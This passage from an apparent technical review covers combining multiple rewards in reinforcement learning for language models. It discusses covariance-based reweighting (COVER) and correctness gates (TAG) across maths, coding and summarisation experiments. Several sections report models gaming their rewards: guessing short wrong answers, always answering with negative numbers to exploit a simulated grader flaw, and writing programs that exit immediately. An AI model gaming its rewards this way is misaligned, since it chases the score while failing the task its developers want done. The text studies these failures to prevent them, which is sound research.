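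Suppose half of a model's responses to a mathematics problem are like A (right but long), 40% are like B (right and short) and 10% are like C (wrong but short). Correctness has a variance of 0.09. Its covariance with brevity is −0.05, because 40% of the responses are both right and short, compared with the 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% expected if the two properties were unrelated. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the covariance between correctness and the total reward is 0.09 − 0.05 = +0.04, so accuracy rises. Doubling the weight on brevity changes that covariance to 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so accuracy starts to fall.

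| Response | Share | Score, equal weights (mean 1.4) | Score, brevity doubled (mean 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 2 |

With the doubled weight, C scores slightly above average, so the update makes this wrong answer more common. But as B becomes more common, the average score soon rises above 2, and C starts to lose probability again. Under the idealised update, accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point and then climb towards 100%.

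Without B, there is no recovery. Lu and Jiang analyse a model that writes only two responses, one better for the objective in question and the other with a higher combined score. Let these be A and C, with the doubled weight on brevity, and let $p_t$ be the probability of C after $t$ steps. Each step then adds the same amount to the log-odds of C:

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+\eta\,(s_C-s_A).$$

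With $\eta=0.1$, C goes from 10% of responses to 50% in 22 steps and to 90% in 44. Over those 44 steps, the average total reward rises from 1.1 to 1.9 while accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. The covariance between correctness and the total reward is $-p_t(1-p_t)$, which is negative from the first step, so a developer who computed it could predict the decline in accuracy.

GRPO's standardisation only shifts and rescales the scores, so it doesn't change the sign of a covariance within a group. Clipping could change it, but Lu and Jiang prove that an objective with a clear expected gain still improves if clipping removes a small enough part of the update.

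### How often interference occurred

Lu and Jiang tested nine scalarisation algorithms, nine models and six datasets, though not in every combination. Five of the algorithms combine the rewards, including a weighted sum with equal weights and the smooth Tchebycheff rule. The other four work with the losses or gradients of the separate objectives. Most runs used an unclipped form of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method.

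The main experiments trained models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with three pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy required the right final answer in a box. Clarity required a boxed answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required a response shorter than the average of all training responses so far. This limit falls as the model's responses get shorter, so a length that earned the reward early in training may not earn it later.

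An objective shows interference if it falls from its peak by more than both the usual noise and 15% of the range it covered during the run, while another objective improves. Lu and Jiang chose 15% because it separated their runs clearly. When they trained a small model on accuracy alone, accuracy fell by at most 11% of its range, compared with 23% to 45% in the runs with all three rewards. By this definition, a run can show interference even if the model ends up far more accurate than before training.

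They ran the nine algorithms and their own method on three small models, for 30 runs in total. Nineteen runs showed interference, and the objective that fell was always accuracy. Eighteen of the 19 were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one only pretrained and one also tuned to follow instructions. The other was on Qwen3-1.7B, from the next generation of the same family, where most methods improved accuracy without a comparable later fall. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, again with only one on Qwen3.

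On the instruction-tuned model, interference left accuracy lower than before training. Accuracy started at 0.48, rose to between 0.53 and 0.58, and then fell to between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except one, which barely changed the model. In the same runs, the average response shrank from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340.

A model's accuracy can also fall because reinforcement learning is unstable, even with a single reward. To check this, Lu and Jiang trained the pretrained-only Qwen2.5 model on each reward separately, with three runs per reward. Before training, its accuracy was 0.020 and its responses averaged 989 tokens.

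| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from combining the rewards. Accuracy was similar early on, at 0.51 with the accuracy reward alone and 0.47 with all three, but the gap widened later. The response lengths suggest that the conciseness reward caused most of the drop, because responses of about 110 tokens probably left too little room for the working. Clear steps and right answers seem compatible, since training on accuracy alone had already raised clarity to 0.893.

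Shorter responses also accompanied the worst failures on other tasks. On MBPP, a set of small Python problems, rewarding conciseness and passing the tests equally lowered the pass rate from 0.565 to 0.424, while the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, the model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The coverage reward, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording the model reproduces, fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The faithfulness reward, which measures how much of the model's wording appears in the reference, rose from 0.155 to 0.794. Very short summaries can score well on faithfulness because the few words they contain can all appear in the reference, but they can't reproduce much of it.

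Several rewards can also improve together. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, training with equal weights raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.85 and clarity from 0.06 to 1.00. The safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, showed no interference either, but its harmlessness reward had little room to change because the toxic-language classifier that produced it already gave the model's responses an average of 0.999 before training. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about conflicts between safety and helpfulness.

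The more elaborate algorithms did not solve the problem. Lu and Jiang also compared all the methods on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. They rewarded constraint following, helpfulness and conciseness, and measured helpfulness by word count, up to 150 words. Equal weights kept all three scores at 0.69 or higher, which only two of the adaptive methods matched. The smooth Tchebycheff rule, which should protect whichever objective is furthest behind, produced one-token responses with a helpfulness of zero. The implementation computed its weights from scores averaged over a batch, so it did not require each response to balance the objectives.

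### Larger models and other Qwen3 experiments

Interference also occurred in larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.74 before training to 0.51 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.50 to 0.38 for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B again improved on everything, and its accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500 and from 0.49 to 0.95 on a set of algebra problems. Lu and Jiang trained each of these models with only one or two algorithms, so the results are better evidence about the models than about the methods.

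In other experiments, extra rewards did harm Qwen3 models. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of their correctness and brevity rewards, it solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 58% when only correct answers earned credit for brevity. When Leng and colleagues trained the pretrained-only Qwen3-4B on four tasks with GDPO, removing the secondary rewards raised its mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3. Whether an extra reward does harm therefore depends on the task and the design of the reward as well as on the model.

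Response length may account for part of the difference between models. Qwen3-8B's responses shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while those of the other large models ended near 100. In the one Qwen3-1.7B run that showed interference, responses shrank to about 210 tokens as accuracy fell by 0.20 from its peak. Perhaps the other Qwen3 runs did better because their responses stayed long enough to include the working, but this doesn't explain why the same rewards shortened some models' responses so much more than others'.

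### Falls that the covariance law misses

Negative covariances were a poor guide to which objectives would decline. Lu and Jiang measured the covariance between each reward and the combined score throughout training. Their best example of negative covariance accompanying a decline is helpfulness on IFEval, whose covariance was negative for 42% of training prompts and which ended 0.04 below its starting value. That decline is small given the standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, and the average covariance, which determines the direction of change under the law, was slightly positive.

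On the safety dataset, helpfulness, again measured by word count, rose from 0.39 to 0.72 even though its average covariance over training was slightly negative. The objectives that fell sharply had almost no negative covariances. On MATH-500, accuracy with equal weights fell from 0.50 to 0.36, although its covariance was negative for practically no prompts. The share of prompts with a negative covariance was zero for the MBPP pass rate and 1.9% for XSum coverage.

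The size of the covariance followed progress more closely. On GSM8K, it averaged 0.057 over the first 35 steps, while accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90, and it averaged 0.009 once accuracy levelled off. Some of this decrease is automatic, because a pass-or-fail reward varies little when nearly every answer passes.

Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law being local, meaning that it describes a single small step. But small accuracy gains at every step could not add up to a decline, so the decline must come from something the law leaves out. The cause may be that real steps are too large for the approximation, or that the law applies to the training prompts while accuracy was measured on separate test prompts.

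The idealised update also changes the probability of each response separately, which a real model can't do, because the same parameters produce all its responses. Suppose half of a model's responses are quick guesses, which are short and always wrong, and half are long attempts, which are right 60% of the time. With equal weights, a response scores 1 for being right and 1 for being short. Right answers therefore score 1 and wrong ones average 0.71, so the covariance between correctness and the total is positive, at +0.06. If training could make the successful attempts more common without the failed ones, accuracy would rise. But it may be impossible to predict which attempts will succeed, in which case training can only change how often the model attempts a problem or guesses. Attempts score 0.6 on average and guesses score 1, so training favours guessing, and accuracy falls from 30% towards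 zero. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which treating the rewards equally leads to the behaviour that earns the easier one.

Opposing gradients, which multi-task learning researchers often treat as a sign that two objectives conflict, don't explain the declines either. Lu and Jiang found that the gradients of their three mathematics rewards were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned.

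### A possible explanation of the differences between models

Lu and Jiang use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition from optimisation theory to explain why the same rewards affect models differently. Training is like climbing a landscape whose height is the expected combined score. The PL condition requires the slope to be steep wherever the height is far below the maximum. A landscape that meets this condition can have a complicated shape, but it has no plateau or lower peak where training could get stuck.

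They derive a lower bound on the steepness. The bound is higher if the model already gives the best response a high probability and if that response has a high score. It is also higher if individual tokens' contributions to the gradient reinforce each other instead of cancelling, and if the model's token scores respond evenly to changes in its parameters. If these conditions fail, training may settle on responses that earn only the easy rewards, such as short, tidy answers that are wrong.

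This account is still a hypothesis. Lu and Jiang did not show that the conditions hold better in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5, because the quantities require too much computation for models of this size. They see the result mainly as an explanatory framework, and a training method based on an approximation to it did not bring the gains they wanted.

The proof also assumes that each prompt has a single best response, but many different responses can get the maximum score on three pass-or-fail rewards. The bound is useful only if the model assigns that best response a high enough probability, which for a 400-token response is at least about 9% even in the most favourable case. Models normally assign far less than that to one exact text of that length.

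Objectives could interfere even if the landscape satisfied the PL condition, because the condition concerns the combined score, which can rise steadily while one of its components falls.

### Raising a weight when covariance is low

Lu and Jiang propose a controller called COVER, which adjusts the weights during training. After each update, it computes the covariance between each reward and the clipped advantages within every rollout group, averages it over the batch, and smooths the result over recent steps. If the smoothed value $\bar c_m$ is below a target $c_m^*$, COVER raises the weight of that reward:

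$$w_m\leftarrow w_m\exp\!\big(0.05\,\max(0,\;c_m^*-\bar c_m)\big).$$

By the covariance law, a larger weight should help an objective by increasing its variance term. In the example with A, B and C and a brevity weight of 2, a correctness weight above 1.11 would make the covariance positive again. The targets are above zero, so COVER can raise a weight before a covariance turns negative. It never lowers a weight, but a reward's share of the total shrinks when the others' weights grow.

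On the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-1.5B, the covariance for accuracy normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16. Lu and Jiang tried several targets for it, with three runs each:

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final conciseness | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
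| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

A target within the normal range made no useful difference. With the highest target, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, closing a little under half of the gap to training on accuracy alone. However, responses became longer, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER doesn't improve every objective at once.

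The covariance never reached a target of 0.20 or more, so in those runs COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, whether or not accuracy was declining. At the setting that worked best, COVER was in effect a schedule that steadily gave accuracy more weight. A fixed weight of 74% on accuracy might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang compared COVER with other fixed weights only on IFEval. In that comparison, holding each weight at its average under COVER gave a lower constraint-following score than COVER (0.676 compared with 0.714) but a higher helpfulness score (0.764 compared with 0.729). Equal weights scored 0.693 on constraint following. The case for adjusting the weights over time is therefore weak.

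COVER's results look stronger in a single run on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy fell by 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.20 under equal weights, and ended at 0.65, the highest of all the methods. With GRPO, however, COVER did no better than equal weights on any of the three small models.

On GSM8K, where the rewards already improved together, covariance-based weighting did little harm. It ended with an accuracy of 0.830, compared with 0.848 for equal weights, and a higher conciseness score. But it raised the accuracy weight on 77% of the steps. Covariance also shrinks when an objective has levelled off at a high value, so low covariance doesn't reliably indicate a problem.

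On MBPP, where the pass rate declined gradually, COVER reduced the size of the decline from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. COVER failed on XSum, where coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps. By then, COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. The share eventually reached 68%, but coverage ended at 0.053, about the same as with equal weights. The formula makes this slow response inevitable. When a covariance is 0.30 below its target, the weight grows by 1.5% per step and takes 46 steps to double.

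The best target also changed with the size of the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, equal weights gave a final accuracy of 0.299, with large differences between runs. A target of 0.10 raised this to 0.449 and made the runs more consistent. But a target of 0.40, the best choice for the small model, gave an average accuracy of 0.160 after 210 steps. That was about half the 0.307 that equal weights gave at that point. Developers would therefore have to tune the targets for each model, much as they now tune the weights.

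Reweighting also becomes less effective once an objective has collapsed. If every summary in a rollout group is four tokens long, their coverage scores hardly differ, so a larger weight has almost no variance to amplify. Lu and Jiang conclude that reversing such a collapse probably requires more than changing the weights.

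## What does a gate do that a smaller weight cannot?

A gate makes one reward count only when another is high enough. Liu and colleagues define it for an auxiliary reward $r_a$, a primary reward $r_p$ and a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_a=\begin{cases} r_a & \text{if } r_p\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The result $\tilde r_a$ is a conditioned reward. Training still adds it to the primary reward, but a response below the threshold earns no auxiliary reward. In the mathematics example, only correct answers can earn the point for brevity.

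A gate and a small weight on brevity both put A above C. The table gives each response's score, with its GRPO advantage in brackets:

| Response | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Equal weights with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, long) | 1 (0) | 0.9 (0.88) | 1 (0.30) |
| B (right, short) | 2 (1.41) | 1.0 (1.10) | 2 (1.51) |
| C (wrong, short) | 1 (0) | 0.1 (−0.88) | 0 (−0.90) |
| D (wrong, long) | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−1.10) | 0 (−0.90) |

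In this group the small weight puts A further ahead of C than the gate does, so it looks like the better choice. But it still scores C slightly higher than D, while the gate scores them the same.

A gated reward can also score right answers by length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer scores $1-\alpha f$, where $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer relative to the other right answers to the same prompt. With $\alpha=0.5$, a right answer of average length scores 0.75.

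If the primary reward is continuous, a gate protects it only at the threshold. In the earlier search-agent example, the retrieval bonus put an answer with an F1 of 0.5 ahead of one with 0.7. A gate that opens at 0.5 would not change that order.

### When every answer is wrong

The small difference between C and D matters on hard prompts. Suppose all four responses are wrong, two of them short and two long. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they score 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the short responses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A brevity weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the weight. With the gate, all four responses score 0, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

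More generally, if $K$ of the $n$ responses in a group share one reward and the rest share a lower one, GRPO gives each of the $K$ better responses an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$, whatever the gap between the two rewards. In a group of eight, a short wrong guess among seven long wrong answers therefore gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a right answer would get in its place.

Groups without a right answer can be common early in training. Before training, the Qwen3-4B model that Li and colleagues used answered about 5% of their problems correctly on a single attempt. If the model had that success rate on every prompt, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers would contain no right answer.

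Smooth length penalties have the same problem. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proves that, for two wrong answers of different lengths, the slope of the penalty cancels out of their advantages. Two different rewards always standardise to +1 and −1, so a wrong answer of 300 tokens gets a full-sized advantage over a wrong answer of 301. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude in the same proof that the advantages grow without limit as the two lengths approach each other.

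The weight disappears because GRPO divides by the standard deviation after applying it. GDPO applies the weights after standardising each reward, so the advantages in the group of four wrong answers would be +0.1 and −0.1. Its final standardisation rescales the whole batch together, so these stay small relative to the advantages on other prompts. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give +0.05 and −0.05. A small weight is therefore safer with either method than with GRPO, although both still reward guessing when every answer is wrong.

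A gate also corrects a weakness of GDPO. In the earlier group of eight, standardising each reward separately ranked one short wrong answer above four long right ones. With a gate, the short wrong answer gets no reward for brevity, so the four right answers get +1 and the four wrong ones get −1.

### Tests of gated length rewards

Liu and colleagues compared gates and weights by training DeepSeek-R1-7B on the correctness and length rewards from their main mathematics experiments. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length, with and without the gate. The table shows accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of responses over the limit. Before training, these were 55.4% and 85.6%.

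| Weight on length | GRPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO | GDPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight on length hardly changed the share of overlong responses. With GDPO and equal weights, adding the gate raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's score. It also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. The benchmark has only 30 problems, with 16 responses to each, so differences of a point or two mean little. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the gate raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%. GRPO's average stayed at 68.3%, although its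 responses became longer.

GDPO preserves the weights, so their weak effect in its ungated runs must have another cause. Even a small weight still rewards brevity, so the model will shorten its answers at any of these weights if it can do so without losing many points for correctness.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from allowing longer answers. Every gated model wrote more overlong responses than any ungated one, and accuracy on AIME may depend on the extra length. A weight well below 0.25 might have given a similar balance without a gate, but Liu and colleagues did not try one.

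They also report that changing the weights has more predictable effects once the gate is in place. This is clearest for GRPO, where each reduction in the weight led to more overlong responses. For GDPO, almost all of the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, tested a gate by training the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with and without it, keeping all other settings the same. Their length reward was highest for the shortest correct answer in a group and lower for longer ones. Models rarely write short solutions unprompted, so Han and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off at several points, made it answer immediately, and added these shorter responses to the group.

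With the gate, the model averaged 63.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and used 2,710 tokens per answer. When wrong answers could also earn the length reward, it averaged 60.2% and used 4,658 tokens, more than the 3,974 it used when trained with no length reward. Han and colleagues suggest that short wrong answers and long right ones earned similar total rewards, which weakened the incentive to shorten the right ones.

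The gated results also depended heavily on the weights, so a gate doesn't remove the need to tune them. The best run had a weight of 1.0 on length and 0.9 on correctness. With 1.5 on length and 1.0 on correctness, the model's answers grew to 4,482 tokens and its accuracy fell to 60.3%, about the same as without the gate.

The same remedy can apply when the auxiliary reward favours longer answers. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model's reasoning became very short after about 70 training steps, so the researchers added a bonus for length. The model then repeated nonsense until it reached the maximum length. When they limited the bonus to a target length, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. Finally, they kept the limit but gave the bonus only for correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a similar correctness gate for search agents.

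### A model of guessing and working

Li and colleagues explain mathematically why an ungated sum can favour guessing. They consider a single prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards, and let the policy choose among three strategies. In terms of the running example, the first two are guessing and working the problem out, and they lead to the four kinds of response with these probabilities:

| Strategy | B (right, short) | A (right, long) | C (wrong, short) | D (wrong, long) |
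|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Work | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

The third strategy always leads to D. The probability of earning both rewards at once, $\eta$, measures how compatible they are. In the remaining cases, working leads to a right answer with probability $\rho$.

Their first theorem concerns symmetric rules, meaning rules that give the same score if the two rewards swap places. The rule must also give more for one reward than for none, and must never lower the score when a response earns an additional reward. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO training ends with the model always guessing, even if it hardly ever guessed at the start. The reason is that guessing has the higher expected score. For a rule $f$, the difference is

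$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid\text{guess}]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid\text{work}]=(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big).$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, adding the two rewards gives a guess an average score of 1.1, because it is right 10% of the time and always short. Working the problem out averages 1.01, because it is right 91% of the time but short only 10% of the time. Training therefore shifts the model from working to guessing, even though guesses are right far less often.

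The theorem describes where training ends but not how long it takes to get there. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations with these values, the model initially works 45% of the time and guesses 5% of the time. Working becomes more common at first, and guessing reaches 99% only after about 10,000 updates. A real training run might stop long before that. The theorem also assumes average updates, with no clipping and no KL penalty.

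The theorem's most questionable assumption is that guessing and working are equally likely to produce a response that is both right and short. Suppose the model can learn to keep its working short, so that working earns both rewards half the time and otherwise earns one reward with probability 0.9. Its expected score is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, compared with 1.1 for guessing, so a plain sum favours working. The theorem therefore applies best to tasks where working through the problem doesn't make the auxiliary reward easier to earn.

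Whether guessing counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants. If only correctness matters, guessing is a failure whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If the weights $w_P$ and $w_A$ reflect how much the designer values the two rewards, guessing is a failure only when $\rho w_P>w_A$, so a designer who values brevity and correctness equally would not consider it a failure.

Li and colleagues propose a gate called Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). One reward $R_*$ serves as the anchor, and the others count only in proportion to it:

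$$R_{\text{TAG}}=R_*\,\frac{1+\sum_k\lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

The sums run over the auxiliary rewards, and each $\lambda_k$ sets the importance of one reward. With correctness as the anchor and $\lambda=1$ for the brevity reward, A scores 0.5, B scores 1, and C and D score 0. These are half the gate's scores in the first table, so GRPO computes the same advantages from them.

Their second theorem states that training with TAG ends with the model always working, from any starting point and for any positive $\lambda$, provided that $\eta<1$ and $\rho>0$. The main step of the proof is that C and D always have the lowest possible score, so their advantages are never positive. In the numerical example, working now scores 0.505 on average and guessing scores 0.1. This result also covers only the eventual outcome, and the change can again take a very long time if working rarely succeeds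 or nearly every guess is right.

### How small would the weight have to be?

Li and colleagues also used their model to calculate when a smaller weight would be enough. They set $\eta=0$, so that no response can earn both rewards, and simulated groups of eight. For each success rate, they looked for the largest ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight that still led the model to work:

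| Success rate of working ($\rho$) | GRPO, starting mostly with working | GRPO, starting mostly with guessing | Without division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | none | 0.3 |

Any brevity weight below the correctness weight is safe under GRPO when the success rate is at least 75%. When the rate is 20% or less, the model ends up guessing, whichever of the two starting points it trains from, even if the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight is only 0.001. This happens because most groups contain no right answer, and standardisation then cancels the brevity weight. Training data normally mix easy and hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

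The last column suggests that dropping the division could be an alternative to the gate. Without the division, the safe limit is the success rate, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would be safe wherever working succeeds more than about 11% of the time. Li and colleagues trained language models without the division, but only with equal weights, so it is unknown whether a small weight would have worked there.

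### What happened in mathematics training

In the mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues combined a reward for correctness with one of two artificial rewards. One was for keeping the response under 200 tokens, the limit in the running example. The other, meant to imitate a flaw in a grading program, was for giving a negative number as the final answer, which was correct for only about 5% of the problems. They trained each model for 500 steps without a KL penalty and tested it on about 1,500 other problems.

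The table shows the share of problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts. The second number is the average response length for the brevity experiments and the share of negative answers for the others.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.0% / 479 | 7.6% / 497 | 14.0% / 0.7% | 7.6% / 0.5% |
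| Correctness only | 48.1% / 328 | 63.4% / 310 | 48.1% / 3.6% | 63.4% / 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 13.8% / 9 | 22.0% / 9 | 2.6% / 99.9% | 4.1% / 100% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% / 40 | 21.3% / 9 | 4.0% / 99.9% | 61.6% / 4.1% |
| TAG | 45.3% / 220 | 58.1% / 175 | 49.4% / 3.3% | 63.2% / 4.1% |

With equal weights and a brevity reward, both Qwen3 models learned to write a number in the required format and nothing else. The 4B model was right on 20.7% of single attempts and solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts, so it must have given much the same guess each time. TAG kept all but about five percentage points of the accuracy that came from training on correctness alone, and the 4B model's responses were 44% shorter.

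A weight of 0.1 on the auxiliary reward prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases, the 4B model with negative answers. Randomly omitting the auxiliary reward for half the groups had the same results. The 4B model learned mathematics faster than the 1.7B model, which fits the theory that a small weight becomes safer as the success rate rises. But this doesn't explain why the same weight failed when the auxiliary reward was for brevity.

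Li and colleagues tried five weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the 1.7B model with the negative-answer reward. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost 100% negative answers and 2% to 3% accuracy, compared with 31% for TAG.

TAG was much less sensitive to its own setting, $\lambda$. In the brevity experiment on the 1.7B model, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% for all values of $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for training on correctness alone.

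The model still gives short wrong answers, even though the gate never rewards them. With $\lambda=1$, 39% of the 1.7B model's responses were short and wrong, and only 16% were short and right. The same parameters produce right and wrong answers, so a model that learns to shorten its right answers will also shorten many of its wrong ones.

The conditions of these experiments made a collapse more likely. Responses were cut off at 512 tokens, and the untrained 4B model's responses averaged 497, so many must have ended before reaching an answer, which made right answers rare at the start. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B could use up to 4,096 tokens and earned the brevity reward for responses below 512. It was right 54% of the time before training. With equal weights, its answers collapsed to nine tokens early in training, then it recovered and fluctuated, ending at 57.9% accuracy. It ended at 66.3%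 with TAG and 70.8% when trained on correctness alone.

In the large model's run with negative answers, accuracy with equal weights stayed close to that of training on correctness alone for most of the run, then fell to 4.4%. With TAG, accuracy ended at 71.1%.

The advantage of gating was smallest when Llama models learned to be brief. Training on correctness alone gave 76.6% accuracy for both the 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, while TAG gave 65.7% and 62.7%. A different scheme, which reduces the weight on brevity to zero once more than half the responses are short, also kept both models above 60%. Some ungated runs reached 55% to 62% because the models learned to reason within the 128-token limit, a possibility that the two-strategy theory leaves out.

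### Fast programs and three rewards

In the coding experiments, the auxiliary reward was for running time instead of brevity. A program earned it by using less than 60 milliseconds of processor time on every test it ran, which some correct programs could do. With equal weights, the 4B model solved 35.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts, down from 45.9% before training. Its programs were fast, averaging 63 milliseconds, but often wrong. With TAG, it solved 59.5% and its programs averaged 434 milliseconds. Training on correctness alone gave about the same solve rate, 59.3%, with an average of 486 milliseconds.

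The gate protected correctness but brought only a modest gain in speed. The share of the 4B model's programs that were both correct and faster than a human solution rose from 16.4% with correctness alone to 21.5% with TAG. For the 1.7B model, it went from 10.3% to 9.9%. The test set had only 185 problems, so small differences may be noise.

When Li and colleagues used the impossible 3-millisecond limit instead, training with equal weights produced programs that exited immediately. The 1.7B model solved none of the problems, and the 4B model solved 10.8%. With TAG, they solved 33.5% and 58.5%, close to the results for correctness alone. A gate can therefore make an impossible auxiliary reward harmless, because no response earns that reward when the gate is used.

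They also trained models with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers together. With a plain sum of the three rewards, both models scored under 2% accuracy. With TAG, the share of negative answers was as low as in training on correctness alone, and around 60% of the responses were short. The 1.7B model reached 25.5% accuracy and the 4B model 45.2%, which is 82% and 90% of their accuracy when trained on correctness alone.

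All these auxiliary rewards were artificial pass-or-fail rules with an obvious shortcut, which makes it easy to see what went wrong. But few developers would reward negative numbers, and a learned score for tone or clarity may not have a shortcut as simple as a bare guess. The experiments are good evidence that a gate blocks obvious shortcuts, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary combinations of rewards need one.

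### When most answers are right

A gate prevents wrong answers from getting a positive advantage, but it doesn't guarantee one for every correct answer. If a second response like B replaces C in the running example, the group is A, B, B and D. The gated scores are then 1, 2, 2 and 0, with a mean of 1.25. A's advantage falls from +0.30 to −0.30, so training makes A less probable even though it is correct.

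Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, an account of building two small models alone, works out when this happens. Let a short right answer score 1, a long right answer $1-\delta$ and a wrong answer 0. If a share $p$ of the group is right, and a share $q$ of those right answers is short, the long right answers have a negative advantage exactly when

$$p>\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta(1-q)}.$$

If $\delta=0.5$ and half of the correct answers are short, the limit is two-thirds. If every answer is correct, long answers have a negative advantage for any positive $\delta$, and standardisation removes the size of the length reward, as it does when every answer is wrong.

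A brevity reward is partly meant to make long correct answers less likely, but it does harm if the model also stops working at length on problems that need it. Vollmer trained a model on mathematics and science with a gated length reward, and after 40 steps it answered 43.9% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. By step 78, when more groups had passed the limit, the score had fallen to 34.3%. Vollmer attributes the drop to the negative advantages on longer correct solutions.

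The proposed fix sets any negative advantage of a correct response to zero. Vollmer used it when training later models for other kinds of task but did not repeat the mathematics and science run, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the decline. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where, for example, 15 of 16 responses are right. Its solution is a length penalty weak enough that a top-scoring response of average length keeps a non-negative advantage.

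*GDEPO* (2026) shows that simply adding auxiliary rewards to the reward for correctness can give a correct response a negative advantage.

### Choosing which reward controls the gate

A gate needs a primary reward. Designers often know which one it is, but Li and colleagues also propose a way of finding out. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the original model $\pi_0$. If $\pi_k$ is the copy trained on reward $k$, the measure is

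$$D_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))\big]}{\text{average length of the responses from }\pi_k}.$$

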